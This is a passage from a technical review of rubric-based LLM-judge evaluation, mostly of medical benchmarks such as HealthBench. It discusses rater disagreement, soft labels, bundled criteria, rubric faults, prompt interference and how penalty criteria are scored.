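| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
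| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are 0.39 (0.28 ÷ 0.72) when information is missing and 0.15 (0.132 ÷ 0.868) when there is no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). For genuine medical ambiguity, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

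Physicians agree just as well when the medicine is unsettled. This may be because a criterion can be about whether the response admits the uncertainty, and physicians can check this even if they would treat the patient differently. They disagree more when information is missing, because each physician may fill the gap with a different assumption. Conversations with missing information may also differ in other ways, so adding the information might not remove all of the extra disagreement.

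These tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, partly because the outcome for any one pair of graders is so unpredictable. Even someone who knew that a case had a 28% chance of disagreement couldn't reliably predict whether its two graders would disagree. Two groups with disagreement rates of 13% and 28% therefore can't explain much of the variation, even though one rate is about twice the other.

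The other clues that Borgohain and Mariathas tried were also weak. Criteria that called for value judgements produced only slightly more disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. A model using features such as the length and wording of the text scored 0.58 at telling disputed cases from undisputed ones, where 0.5 is chance. An evaluator therefore can't yet predict which cases will be disputed and send only those to a larger panel.

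### Three meanings of 0.67

Once a criterion can have a value between 0 and 1, it matters what the number describes. A value of 0.67 has at least three possible meanings:

| Meaning | What it describes | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three raters say yes | Opinion among the raters | Asking more raters |
| The judge is 67% sure | The judge's uncertainty about a true answer | Better evidence, which should move it towards 0 or 1 |
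| The criterion is two-thirds fulfilled | How much of the requirement the response contains | Editing the response |

How much of a criterion a response fulfils can differ completely from the share of raters who would say it is met. If a criterion has several required parts and a response fulfils two-thirds of them, the response still doesn't meet the criterion, so every careful rater should say no. With "get checked if you still feel unwell next week", a judge could be almost certain that two-thirds of physicians would say yes. A soft score of 0.67 would then mean the judge confidently predicts that physicians will disagree, whereas under the second view it would mean the judge is unsure about S.

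On a criterion worth 3 points, the scoring software awards about 2 points for a score of 0.67 under all three interpretations. If the score is the share of physicians who say yes, 2 points is the average they would award. If it is a calibrated probability, 2 points is the expected award. But if it measures partial fulfilment, the response gets partial credit, which HealthBench's template rules out.

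### The agreement ceiling

When raters disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. If a share r of raters say yes, a yes verdict matches a randomly chosen rater with probability r, and a no verdict with probability 1 − r. A judge that picks yes at random with probability v matches with probability vr + (1 − v)(1 − r), which always lies between those two values. The highest possible agreement rate is therefore the larger of r and 1 − r. For example, if two-thirds of raters say yes, the highest possible rate is about 67%.

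Two randomly chosen raters agree even less often, with probability r² + (1 − r)², or 56% in this example. A judge that always gives the majority answer therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands the response no better than they do.

If every case is treated as having two graders, HealthBench's rate of disagreement puts its average ceiling between 77.5% and 87%. The lower figure applies if physicians split evenly on some cases and agree completely on the rest, and the higher applies if opinion is equally lopsided on every case. This helps explain how an open model in *MeditronFO* (2026) could match the physicians' labels slightly better than other physicians did, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 against 0.672.

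Comparing a judge with the majority label can make it look even better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. On average, 65.2% of raters sided with the majority, and two raters agreed 56.0% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, more often than the average rater did. If it matched the majority equally often on close and lopsided pairs, it would agree with a random rater about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348), only slightly more often than another person would.

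In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating such a pooled label as the one correct answer. For a fairer comparison on three software engineering benchmarks, they held out one human rater at a time and measured how well that person matched the median of the others. The best AI judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall.

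Some judges still appeared to do better than people on the most disputed items. He and his colleagues found that the method of selecting these items can produce this result. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so those raters are bound to show low agreement, while the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. When the team put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage in assessing whether a summary covered the code adequately.

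### Alternatives to a majority label

A soft label keeps the share of raters who said yes, such as 0.67, instead of rounding it to 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes a growing body of research arguing that a single majority label can discard meaningful information about disagreement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes the distribution of human labels as its target and contrasts this with methods that try to recover a hidden true label. A judge is then accurate if it predicts 0.67, and its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the soft label.

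Soft labels are expensive because estimating a share takes many raters. If two-thirds of all physicians would say yes, the share among three random physicians has a standard deviation of 0.27. A 95% interval of ±0.1 would take about 85 physicians per case. With HealthBench's usual two graders, the share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Soft labels also give careless answers the same weight as careful ones.

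Another approach lets each rater give more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of answers that a rater considers reasonable a response set. For a yes-or-no criterion, this can be "yes", "no" or both. Raters usually have to choose one answer, so when a rater accepts both, the label doesn't record that the other would also have been acceptable.

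Two imaginary panels show what this loses. In the first, 60% of physicians accept only "met" and 40% accept only "not met". In the second, 20% accept only "met" and 80% accept both, half of whom choose "met" when they have to pick one. Both panels produce 60% "met" labels, but "met" is unreasonable to 40% of the first panel and to nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers are enough to recover the response sets only if the instructions give raters an option for every possible set. More raters don't solve the problem, but a "maybe" option does if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

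The distinction affects which judge an evaluator would choose. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It measures how well judges match people's decisions about which content to filter, or estimate how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected by agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse on these measures than judges selected using response sets. The main reason was that people and models can accept the same answers but choose differently between them when forced to pick one.

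The size of this effect is uncertain because the datasets contained only people's forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, and tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The losses grew as the assumed rate rose. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

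Response sets also let whoever uses the score decide how to count disputed cases. If a negative criterion describes a dangerous recommendation, a hospital could deduct the points whenever "met" is a reasonable answer. A developer measuring tone might count disputed cases in the response's favor.

Adjudication keeps a single label but has someone examine the disagreement first. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues had two physicians independently check model responses against the criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements, and a group centred on the paper's physician authors resolved the rest. This works well when one physician has overlooked a sentence, since the other can point to it. When both have read the response correctly but understand the criterion differently, the group is deciding what the criterion will mean. Later raters and judges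 can apply that decision if the rubric's writers add it to the wording, for example by specifying that the response must mention fever, but a judge can't take it into account if it is recorded only in the label.

### Can guidelines provide the answer?

Critics of the fourth view can reply that a medical claim, such as a stated dose, can be right or wrong whatever clinicians think of it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians judged whether a response was factually accurate. The clinicians disagreed in 1,258 of them (24.6%), slightly more often than for HealthBench's criteria in general. Some of these disagreements may concern how serious an omission or simplification must be to count as inaccurate, but others probably have a right answer that one clinician missed.

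Published guidelines offer a check that doesn't depend on the graders. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence and generates its own rubrics from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid tested how far the clinicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional already match such sources. They set aside 150 of the 1,135 criteria as non-clinical, such as those about formatting, and had an AI system search guidelines and similar documents for a passage supporting each of the other 985.

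| Result | Clinical criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
| The document does not cover it | 67 | 7% |
| The document contradicts it | 28 | 3% |
| The document reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 1% |

Kaul and Khurshid checked the results by hand and lowered the first figure to 86% to allow for mistakes. Either figure is good evidence that most of these criteria are medically sound. An outside source can also help when criteria conflict. For example, Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric in which one criterion gave 7 points for stopping a medication and another took away 10 points for it.

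Guidelines do not always give the right treatment for a particular patient, however. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old heart patient who was taking one drug that caused swelling and a second drug to treat the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, followed the guidelines for heart failure and suggested a higher dose of the second drug. The patient's physician instead stopped the first drug and reduced the second, and the treatment worked. A criterion based on the guidelines could have penalized the physician's better plan.

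More importantly for a judge's verdicts, the 89% concerns the content of the criteria, and the check did not involve grading responses. Kaul and Khurshid note that in the original HealthBench, too, clinicians agreed in advance on which criteria were relevant to a conversation but never reached a consensus on whether each response met them. A guideline can show that someone with a persistent fever should see a doctor, but not whether "get checked if you still feel unwell next week" gives that advice.

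## Does each criterion describe one yes-or-no event?

Whether people read a verdict as the truth, a probability or an error-prone measurement, they assume that the criterion describes one event that either happened in the response or didn't. "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" fits that assumption well, but "Mentions at least one of the following five warning signs" describes five events and a rule for combining them.

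Rubric writers prefer yes-or-no questions because they expect graders to agree on them more often. Metwally and McDuff (2025), in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, describe a test of this idea at Google. The team took questions that graders had used to rate health answers on Likert scales, which offer several levels, and broke them into a longer list of narrow yes-or-no questions. Graders agreed with each other significantly more on the yes-or-no questions. Grading with the full list took too long, so the team kept only the questions relevant to each answer. This cut grading time by more than half and made the method faster than the Likert scales. Agreement stayed high even when an AI model chose the relevant questions, although it chose correctly only 77% of the time.

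The yes-or-no questions were also better at detecting bad answers. The team had a language model answer questions about 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, once with all of each person's health data and once without the key test results. An automated judge using the yes-or-no questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without the test results. With the rating scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

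The comparison changed both the format and the number of questions, so some of the improvement may come from asking more and narrower questions. Other evidence is less favourable to yes-or-no answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and language models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour answer options in certain positions on a list. For five of the six judges, this bias was weakest with three or five options rather than two or nine.

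### Several requirements in one criterion

A bundled criterion joins several separately checkable requirements with "all of" or "at least one of", and the choice of phrase can greatly change how many responses pass. Suppose a criterion has four independent parts, each true of half of all responses. The average response fulfils 50% of the parts, but 93.75% of responses pass if the criterion requires at least one part (1 − 0.5⁴), and only 6.25% pass if it requires all four (0.5⁴).

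A bundle still has a yes-or-no answer, so S exists. However, the judge has to make several decisions to reach one verdict, and a mistake on any of them can make the verdict wrong. If the judge gets each of four parts right 95% of the time, independently, it recognises that all four are true only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the criterion requires "at least one" and none of the four is true, the judge wrongly gives credit 19% of the time.

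The error rate also depends on how many of the bundled parts a response fulfils. The judge wrongly passes a response 4.3% of the time (0.95³ × 0.05) if it lacks one of four required parts, but only 0.2% of the time if it lacks two. If a weak model's answers lack several parts and a stronger model's answers lack only one, error rates estimated from the weak model would therefore be too low for the stronger one.

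Guides for rubric writers recommend one requirement per criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) suggests splitting "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" in two. The combined criterion is false of a response that gives the alphabet but not the number of letters. *Rubricon* makes an exception for parts that are useful only together, such as the latitude and longitude of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. When a criterion still combines several requirements, the judge's instructions usually rule out partial credit. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to count partial satisfaction as 0 and not to confuse words such as "exactly", "at least" and "every".

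### Splitting the bundles and grading again

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how much bundling changes scores on medical benchmarks, using a method they call split-and-regrade. They replaced each bundled criterion with one criterion per part and divided the points equally, so an 8-point criterion with four parts became four criteria worth 2 points each. The same judge then regraded the same responses, with the rest of the rubric unchanged.

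Splitting the two kinds of bundle should move scores in opposite directions. Suppose a response fulfils one of the four parts. If the criterion required "at least one", the score falls from 8 points to 2 after the split. If it required "all", the score rises from 0 to 2. Both predictions reverse for a negative criterion. For example, a response with one of four listed faults loses 8 points under "at least one" but only 2 after the split, so its score rises. If the judge had merely become stricter or more lenient between the two rounds, scores would have moved the same way for both kinds of bundle.

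The main test was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations. Its writers always marked bundles with the same two phrases, which made them easy to split. Splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores in the conversations that contained them, by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own answers and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Splitting "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained them. Across the whole benchmark, the changes were smaller (−3.1 to −6.0 points for "at least one" and +2.7 for "all of") because many conversations had no bundle.

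These results match the predictions, and the answers help explain why. In 52 of the 219 "at least one" bundles that the software could break into parts, the response fulfilled exactly one part and earned full credit for the minimum.

The opposite shifts don't show how much of the change comes from the scoring rule, though. Splitting would change scores even with a perfect judge, but it also means the judge no longer has to get a whole list right at once, which would move scores in the predicted directions too. In the example with four true parts, splitting an "all of" bundle would raise the average credit from 81% to 95%, although the response deserved full marks under both versions. Splitting an "at least one" bundle with no true parts would lower the average undeserved credit from 19% to 5%.

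Dixit and Hosseini also had two other judges, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, each grade six models' answers to 512 of the conversations. Splitting all the bundles lowered every model's score, by 1.7 to 2.9 points under Qwen and 0.6 to 2.2 under GLM. The ranking of the six models stayed the same under both judges, and none of the gaps between models changed significantly. When they added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one judge.

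The effect was much smaller on LiveMedBench, a medical benchmark with 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. Splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and splitting "all of" bundles raised them by at most about 0.6. Responses fulfilled exactly one part of an "at least one" bundle only about 10% of the time, compared with 24% on HealthBench Professional, so fewer criteria could change value. LiveMedBench also has no standard phrases for bundles, so the team used a program to find them. When two language models checked a sample of the program's splits, one rated 73% of them sound and the other 27%. Some of the small effect may therefore come from splitting criteria that were not bundles.

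On MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, splitting mostly raised scores. The benchmark has 609 "at least one" bundles, and 53% of them are penalties, compared with 45% on LiveMedBench and 11% on HealthBench Professional. Scores rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points for all four models under Qwen. Under GLM, they rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points for three models, and the fourth model's score hardly changed. Only three of the eight 95% intervals exclude zero, so this rise is less certain than the fall on HealthBench Professional. The models' rankings again stayed the same.

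None of this shows that the original scores were wrong. Dixit and Hosseini caution that "at least one of" or "all of" may be what the expert intended, and that clinicians would have to decide which scoring better reflects a response's quality. If a criterion asks for at least one suitable painkiller, naming one is enough, and splitting the criterion would penalize a response for not listing them all. Their advice to write bundled requirements as separate criteria therefore goes further than their evidence. Splitting may also make some omissions harder to notice. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which, on tasks where completeness was important, judges that assessed a response as a whole against a detailed rubric did better than judges that assessed one criterion at a time.

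### How common are faulty criteria?

To find out how often criteria are bundled, Dixit and Hosseini used a list of rubric faults from *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026). Three experts at the data company Snorkel AI built the list by criticising 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and some by language models. They revised it over four rounds until they stopped finding new kinds of fault.

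| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" or "appropriate" with no standard for them |
| Non-atomic | Bundles requirements that could earn points separately |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check but provides no facts or method for it |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or is stricter than the task requires |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the task requires |
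| Hackable | Lets a poor response earn a top score, for example through length |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad responses similar scores |
| Redundant | Rewards or penalizes the same thing more than once |

The experts agreed fairly well about which faults a rubric had. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 87% of the time, and their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the eight faults, bundling had the lowest kappa, at 0.54.

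Language models are less reliable at finding bundles. On 50 new rubrics, the best detector in the study had an F1 score of 0.70 for non-atomic rubrics. A detector that flagged every rubric would have scored about 0.63, because the experts had found this fault in nearly half of them.

The uncertainty was much greater when Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for faults in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic, but the lowest of the five figures was 11.4%. The models flagged between 12.4% and 89.7% of rubrics as low signal, a fault that applies to the whole rubric. They also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. Agreement was higher when models graded responses against the criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88.

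This contrast probably reflects the questions. A criterion usually describes something to look for in the response, but whether a requirement is "unnecessarily strict" depends on what the task needed, so a question about rubric faults can itself be subjective and ungrounded. About 12% of MentalHealthBench's criteria contain one of the two standard phrases, yet each of two models flagged only about 6% of those criteria as non-atomic. The models may not have missed the bundling, because a model that treats "at least one of" as a sensible requirement would not flag it.

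By majority vote, the five models classified 11.3% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as non-atomic and 55.9% as misaligned or rigid. The second figure is compatible with Kaul and Khurshid's finding that guidelines support most of the benchmark's clinical criteria, because a criterion can be medically sound and still require something the user never asked for. But the models agree so poorly that their majority vote is weak evidence for any exact percentage. Split-and-regrade does not depend on these rates for HealthBench Professional, since the standard phrases identify the bundles.

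### What a yes or no leaves out

Even a criterion with a single requirement can fail in several ways. In the antibiotics example, one criterion is that the response advises seeing a doctor if a fever persists. A strict judge might answer "no" in all of these cases:

| Situation | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| Partial fulfilment | A warning to watch for a persistent fever, with no mention of a doctor |
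| Omission | Nothing about fever or doctors |
| Contradiction | A claim that a persistent fever doesn't need a doctor |
| Not applicable | Nothing about fever, because the user has already ruled it out |
| Cannot tell | A link to advice on when to see a doctor, which the judge can't open |

The difference between omission and contradiction can be medically important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. For most kinds of criteria, the judge chose between "met", "error" and "omission", or "partial" where the criterion allowed it. When models recommended initial tests, they omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. When they determined the stage of the cancer, they omitted 3.1% and got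 48.2% wrong. Yes-or-no verdicts would have shown many failures at both steps, but not that the failures were mostly omitted tests in the first and incorrect staging in the second. A checklist could reduce the omissions but is less likely to correct a misunderstanding of the staging rules.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a similar set of verdicts to test whether answers are factually complete. Its judge chooses among "meets", "partially meets", "missing" and "contradicts". An answer partially meets a requirement if it gives the reader the right general idea but lacks the precise detail. It contradicts a requirement only if the conflict is serious enough to mislead the reader.

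More options can make agreement harder. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, compared judges with people using two verdicts, then added partial credit as a third. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between responses. Some of the drop is inevitable, because a third option makes guessing less successful. If the correct answers were evenly spread, random guessing would score 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. The average judge was about 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score with two verdicts and about 32% with three, which is still a real loss but smaller than the drop in raw scores. Agreement also can't show whether the third verdict was useful, because merging any two verdicts removes every disagreement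 between them.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their judge matched clinical experts on 69% to 78% of criteria with up to four possible verdicts, and on 85% to 91% of those with two. The experts agreed with one another on the four-way criteria about as often as the judge agreed with them, so the judge was not the main cause of the lower agreement. The number of options may explain only part of the difference, because the criteria also differed in content. The two-way criteria were about unsupported claims and safety, while some of the four-way ones required judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

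Extra verdicts also make it harder to correct for a judge's errors. Sensitivity and specificity describe every possible mistake when there are two verdicts, but with four, each true state can be mistaken for three others, so an evaluator has to estimate 12 error rates from the same human labels. The evaluator can avoid some of this extra estimation by asking separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response discusses a persistent fever and whether its advice about the fever is right.

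A criterion is "not applicable" when it doesn't belong in the rubric for that conversation. Suppose a 2-point criterion doesn't apply and the response earns 6 of the other 8 points. Its score is 0.8 if the judge marks the criterion as met, 0.6 if the judge marks it as unmet, and 0.75 if the software removes it from the calculation. *PReMISE* (2026) has a judge check separately whether a response to the prompt could succeed or fail on a criterion at all. Google's filter for relevant questions did much the same, but it was 77% accurate, so relevance can be misjudged too.

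Sometimes a criterion applies and may well have a true answer, but the judge can't tell whether the response meets it. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has a "cannot assess" verdict for these cases, which the judge is supposed to use only when it can't make a reasonable inference. Its multiple-choice criteria can have a separate "not applicable" option. The distinction affects the score because it is fair to remove a criterion that doesn't apply, but a person should grade one the judge can't assess, as they should whenever a judge abstains.

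### When criteria share a prompt

HealthBench's software calls the judge once per criterion, so the verdict on one criterion can't affect the verdict on another. Grading the whole rubric in one call is cheaper, and Peng and colleagues include a prompt for it. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses separate calls for its main results to guard against the halo effect.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent used 500 HealthBench conversations with up to 10 criteria each. The table shows how often two of their judges, both open models, kept the same verdict on the same criterion and response.

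| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other criteria from the rubric added | 88.7% | 73.3% |
| Criteria reordered | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 75.5% |

Random variation can't explain these changes, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the prompt stayed the same. Adding criteria from an unrelated conversation still changed about one in nine of the larger model's verdicts. For Qwen3-32B, adding one criterion had nearly as much effect as adding seven, since 89.5% of verdicts stayed the same when criteria were judged in pairs and 88.4% when they were judged in groups of eight.

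The paper emphasises that Qwen3-32B gave fully matching verdicts in only 36% of conversations. That is not far above the 30% expected if each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same (0.887¹⁰).

Grading each criterion separately makes its verdict independent of the rest of the rubric, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers treated the verdict from a separate call as the standard and trained judges to match it when grading criteria together. They acknowledge that related criteria sometimes provide useful context, and their comparison with GPT-4.1 supports this. Before the training, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of criteria when it graded them separately and 81.5% when it graded them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it graded them together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%).

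Xu and colleagues found that the order of criteria also affects ratings. Their six judges rated short stories on six qualities and news summaries on four, from 1 to 5, with all the qualities in one prompt. The researchers rotated the order so that each quality appeared equally often in every position. Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. The largest difference between a quality's average ratings in its best and worst positions was 0.80 points. The prompt did not allow any explanation, and ratings from 1 to 5 can vary more than yes-or-no verdicts, so the effect may differ in size for rubrics like HealthBench's.

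Averaging ratings over several orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Averaging requires several calls per response, which reduces the savings from grading criteria together.

If a judge grades criteria together, its verdict V on one criterion can change when someone adds or moves another, even though satisfaction S stays the same. Two versions of a rubric may then produce different scores on the criteria they share. Error rates also apply only to the grading method under which they were measured, so a human-labelled sample that the judge graded one criterion at a time can't be used to correct scores from a judge that saw the whole rubric.

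## What does "met" mean for a criterion with negative points?

Even a criterion that describes a single yes-or-no event can confuse a judge if the event is a fault. In the antibiotics example, the response warns against taking the leftover pills, so the correct verdict on "Recommends taking the leftover antibiotics" is "not met". That is a good result here, unlike on the other three criteria. If a judge answers "met" because the response handled the issue well, the software subtracts points from a good answer.

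### Two ways to score a fault

HealthBench uses what might be called the penalty form, in which "met" means the fault is present and the software subtracts points. The avoidance form instead rewrites the criterion as "Does not recommend taking the leftover antibiotics", so a "yes" means the fault is absent and earns the response 4 points. The science rubrics in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* use the avoidance form.

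With correct verdicts, the two forms give these scores:

| Response | Penalty form | Avoidance form |
|---|---|---|
| The example response | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.857 |
| The same response, but recommending the pills | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 | 8 ÷ 14 = 0.571 |
| An empty response | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 | 4 ÷ 14 = 0.286 |
| A response that only recommends the pills | −4 ÷ 10 = −0.40 | 0 ÷ 14 = 0 |

The avoidance form adds 4 points to every response's total and to the maximum. More generally, let P be the sum of the positive points, N the sum of the penalties written as a positive number, and s the score in the penalty form. Then

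avoidance score = (P × s + N) ÷ (P + N)

P and N are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so s and the avoidance score always rank those answers in the same order. The avoidance score also equals the second score that Akyürek and colleagues report for PRBench, which measures where a response's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals.

The formula also works for graded verdicts. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, where a higher score on a fault means a larger penalty. In their worked example, positive criteria worth 10 and 5 points score 4 and 2, and a fault worth −10 scores 3. The answer gets (40 + 10 − 30) ÷ 60, or 33.3%. In the avoidance form, it would get 60%, because it would earn a quarter of the 10 points for avoiding the fault.

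The most visible difference is the credit for an empty answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas with criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, puts penalties in the denominator so that the best possible response gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Penalties account for about 10% of all the points in its rubrics, so an empty answer that avoids every fault would get roughly 10 out of 100. However, some negative criteria describe omissions, such as "Fails to mention drug interactions", and an empty answer meets those.

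HealthBench clips a negative overall average to zero, but it does not clip the scores of individual responses. *MOREBENCH* criticises its method because clipping negative scores to zero hides the difference between an answer that does nothing and one that does harm. This is a fair objection to benchmarks that clip each response's score, but not to HealthBench.

The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* shows how easy it is to get the signs wrong. It multiplies each weight by its sign, which turns −3 into +3, and then by 1 if the response meets the criterion or −1 if it does not. Read literally, the formula raises the score when a response commits a fault, although the text says that meeting a negative criterion should lower the score. The software may well do what the text describes.

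Some researchers want harmful answers to score below zero. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) had people grade four models' answers to 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. They kept negative scores because a wrong answer with invented details is misleading as well as unhelpful. Ten of the 124 answers scored below zero, the lowest at −44.8%.

In this benchmark, experts wrote the positive criteria in advance but listed each model's faults only after reading its answer. N therefore differs between answers to the same prompt, and the two forms are no longer guaranteed to rank those answers identically. Suppose one answer earns 5 of 10 points without any faults, and another earns 8 but has a fault worth 4. In the penalty form, the first answer scores 0.50 and the second scores 0.40. If the avoidance form counts only the faults listed for each answer, the first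 still scores 0.50, but the second scores 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 and ranks higher.

### When the choice changes which model wins

Even with a shared list of faults for each prompt, the two forms can rank models differently when a benchmark averages scores over prompts. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts with 10 positive points each. The first has no penalties, and the second has penalties totaling 10 points.

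| | Prompt without penalties | Prompt with penalties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, penalty form | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model B, penalty form | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Model A, avoidance form | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Model B, avoidance form | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

Model A wins in the penalty form and model B in the avoidance form, although every verdict is the same. The avoidance form multiplies the gap between two models on a prompt by P ÷ (P + N), which halves model A's lead on the second prompt and leaves model B's lead on the first unchanged. If penalties made up the same share of the points on every prompt, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the ranking could not change.

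The effect is probably small for most pairs of models. Wu and colleagues used DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in which 415 of the 3,934 criteria describe faults, with shares ranging from 8% in finance to 14% in law. If these criteria carried the same share of the points, the avoidance form would multiply gaps between models by about 0.92 in finance and 0.86 in law, which could change the order only of models that were already close. The share can vary more between individual prompts than between domains, so anyone reporting a narrow lead should check it under both forms.

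### What graders are told about faults

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the HealthBench template for judges, which instructs the judge to report whether the criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". In one example, a user asks whether smoking is healthy and the assistant correctly answers that it is not. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the correct verdict is false, because the assistant did give accurate information. In a second example, the criterion "overly verbose" is likewise false for a concise response.

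*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria, gives the judge a longer explanation. Its prompt includes similar examples, followed by a separate passage on negative criteria. According to this passage, a negative criterion may mention what a good response would contain, but only to explain the fault, and the judge should consider only whether the fault is present. The prompt ends by telling the judge whether the criterion being graded is negative.

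One of the benchmark's criteria shows why the extra explanation could help. It subtracts 8 points if an answer treats two people as having agreed on a loan "without questioning that characterization or providing counterarguments". A good answer questions whether they agreed on a loan and provides counterarguments. A judge that finds both may treat them as requirements the answer has satisfied and mark the criterion "met", and the good answer would then lose 8 points.

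Under the same prompt, the judge must mark a criterion as not met if the relevant passage in the response is too general or matches the criterion only after several steps of inference. This makes grading harsher for positive criteria but more lenient for negative ones, because vaguely worded bad advice may escape the penalty. An evaluator who wants to be cautious about dangerous advice might therefore need the opposite instruction for negative criteria.

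Chen and colleagues did not test the prompt with and without the passage on faults, so it is unclear how much the explanation helps. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of criteria on average, but they did not report agreement separately for positive and negative criteria.

### How mistakes change the score

A false "met" wrongly raises a response's score on a positive criterion and wrongly lowers it on a negative one. A false "not met" does the reverse. A judge that leans towards "met" therefore gives too much credit for the qualities a rubric rewards and takes off too many points for the faults it penalizes.

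The avoidance form reverses the effect of this second error on the score. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 10% of unmet criteria as met and makes no other mistakes. In the penalty form, the example response has two unmet criteria, worth +2 and −4. The judge's mistakes change its total by 0.1 × (2 − 4) = −0.2 points on average, so the score falls from 0.80 to 0.78. In the avoidance form, only the criterion about allergies, worth +2, is unmet. The mistakes add 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points on average, so the score rises from 0.857 to 0.871.

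Rewording a criterion therefore gives the judge a different question, on which it may make different errors. Rescaling the score afterwards, as Akyürek and colleagues do, keeps the same verdicts. The formula that links the two forms of the criterion is exact only if the judge always gives opposite answers to "Does the response recommend the pills?" and "Does the response avoid recommending the pills?"

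Zhu's judge often credited science answers with elements they lacked but almost never overlooked elements they contained. A pass mark applied to its scores would therefore let through more answers than the same pass mark applied to the true scores. A judge with the same error rates on faults would report a fault in about one in ten answers that did not contain it, so a pass mark could wrongly exclude good answers. Zhu's checklists covered only elements that an answer should contain, so we don't know whether judges make the same errors on faults.

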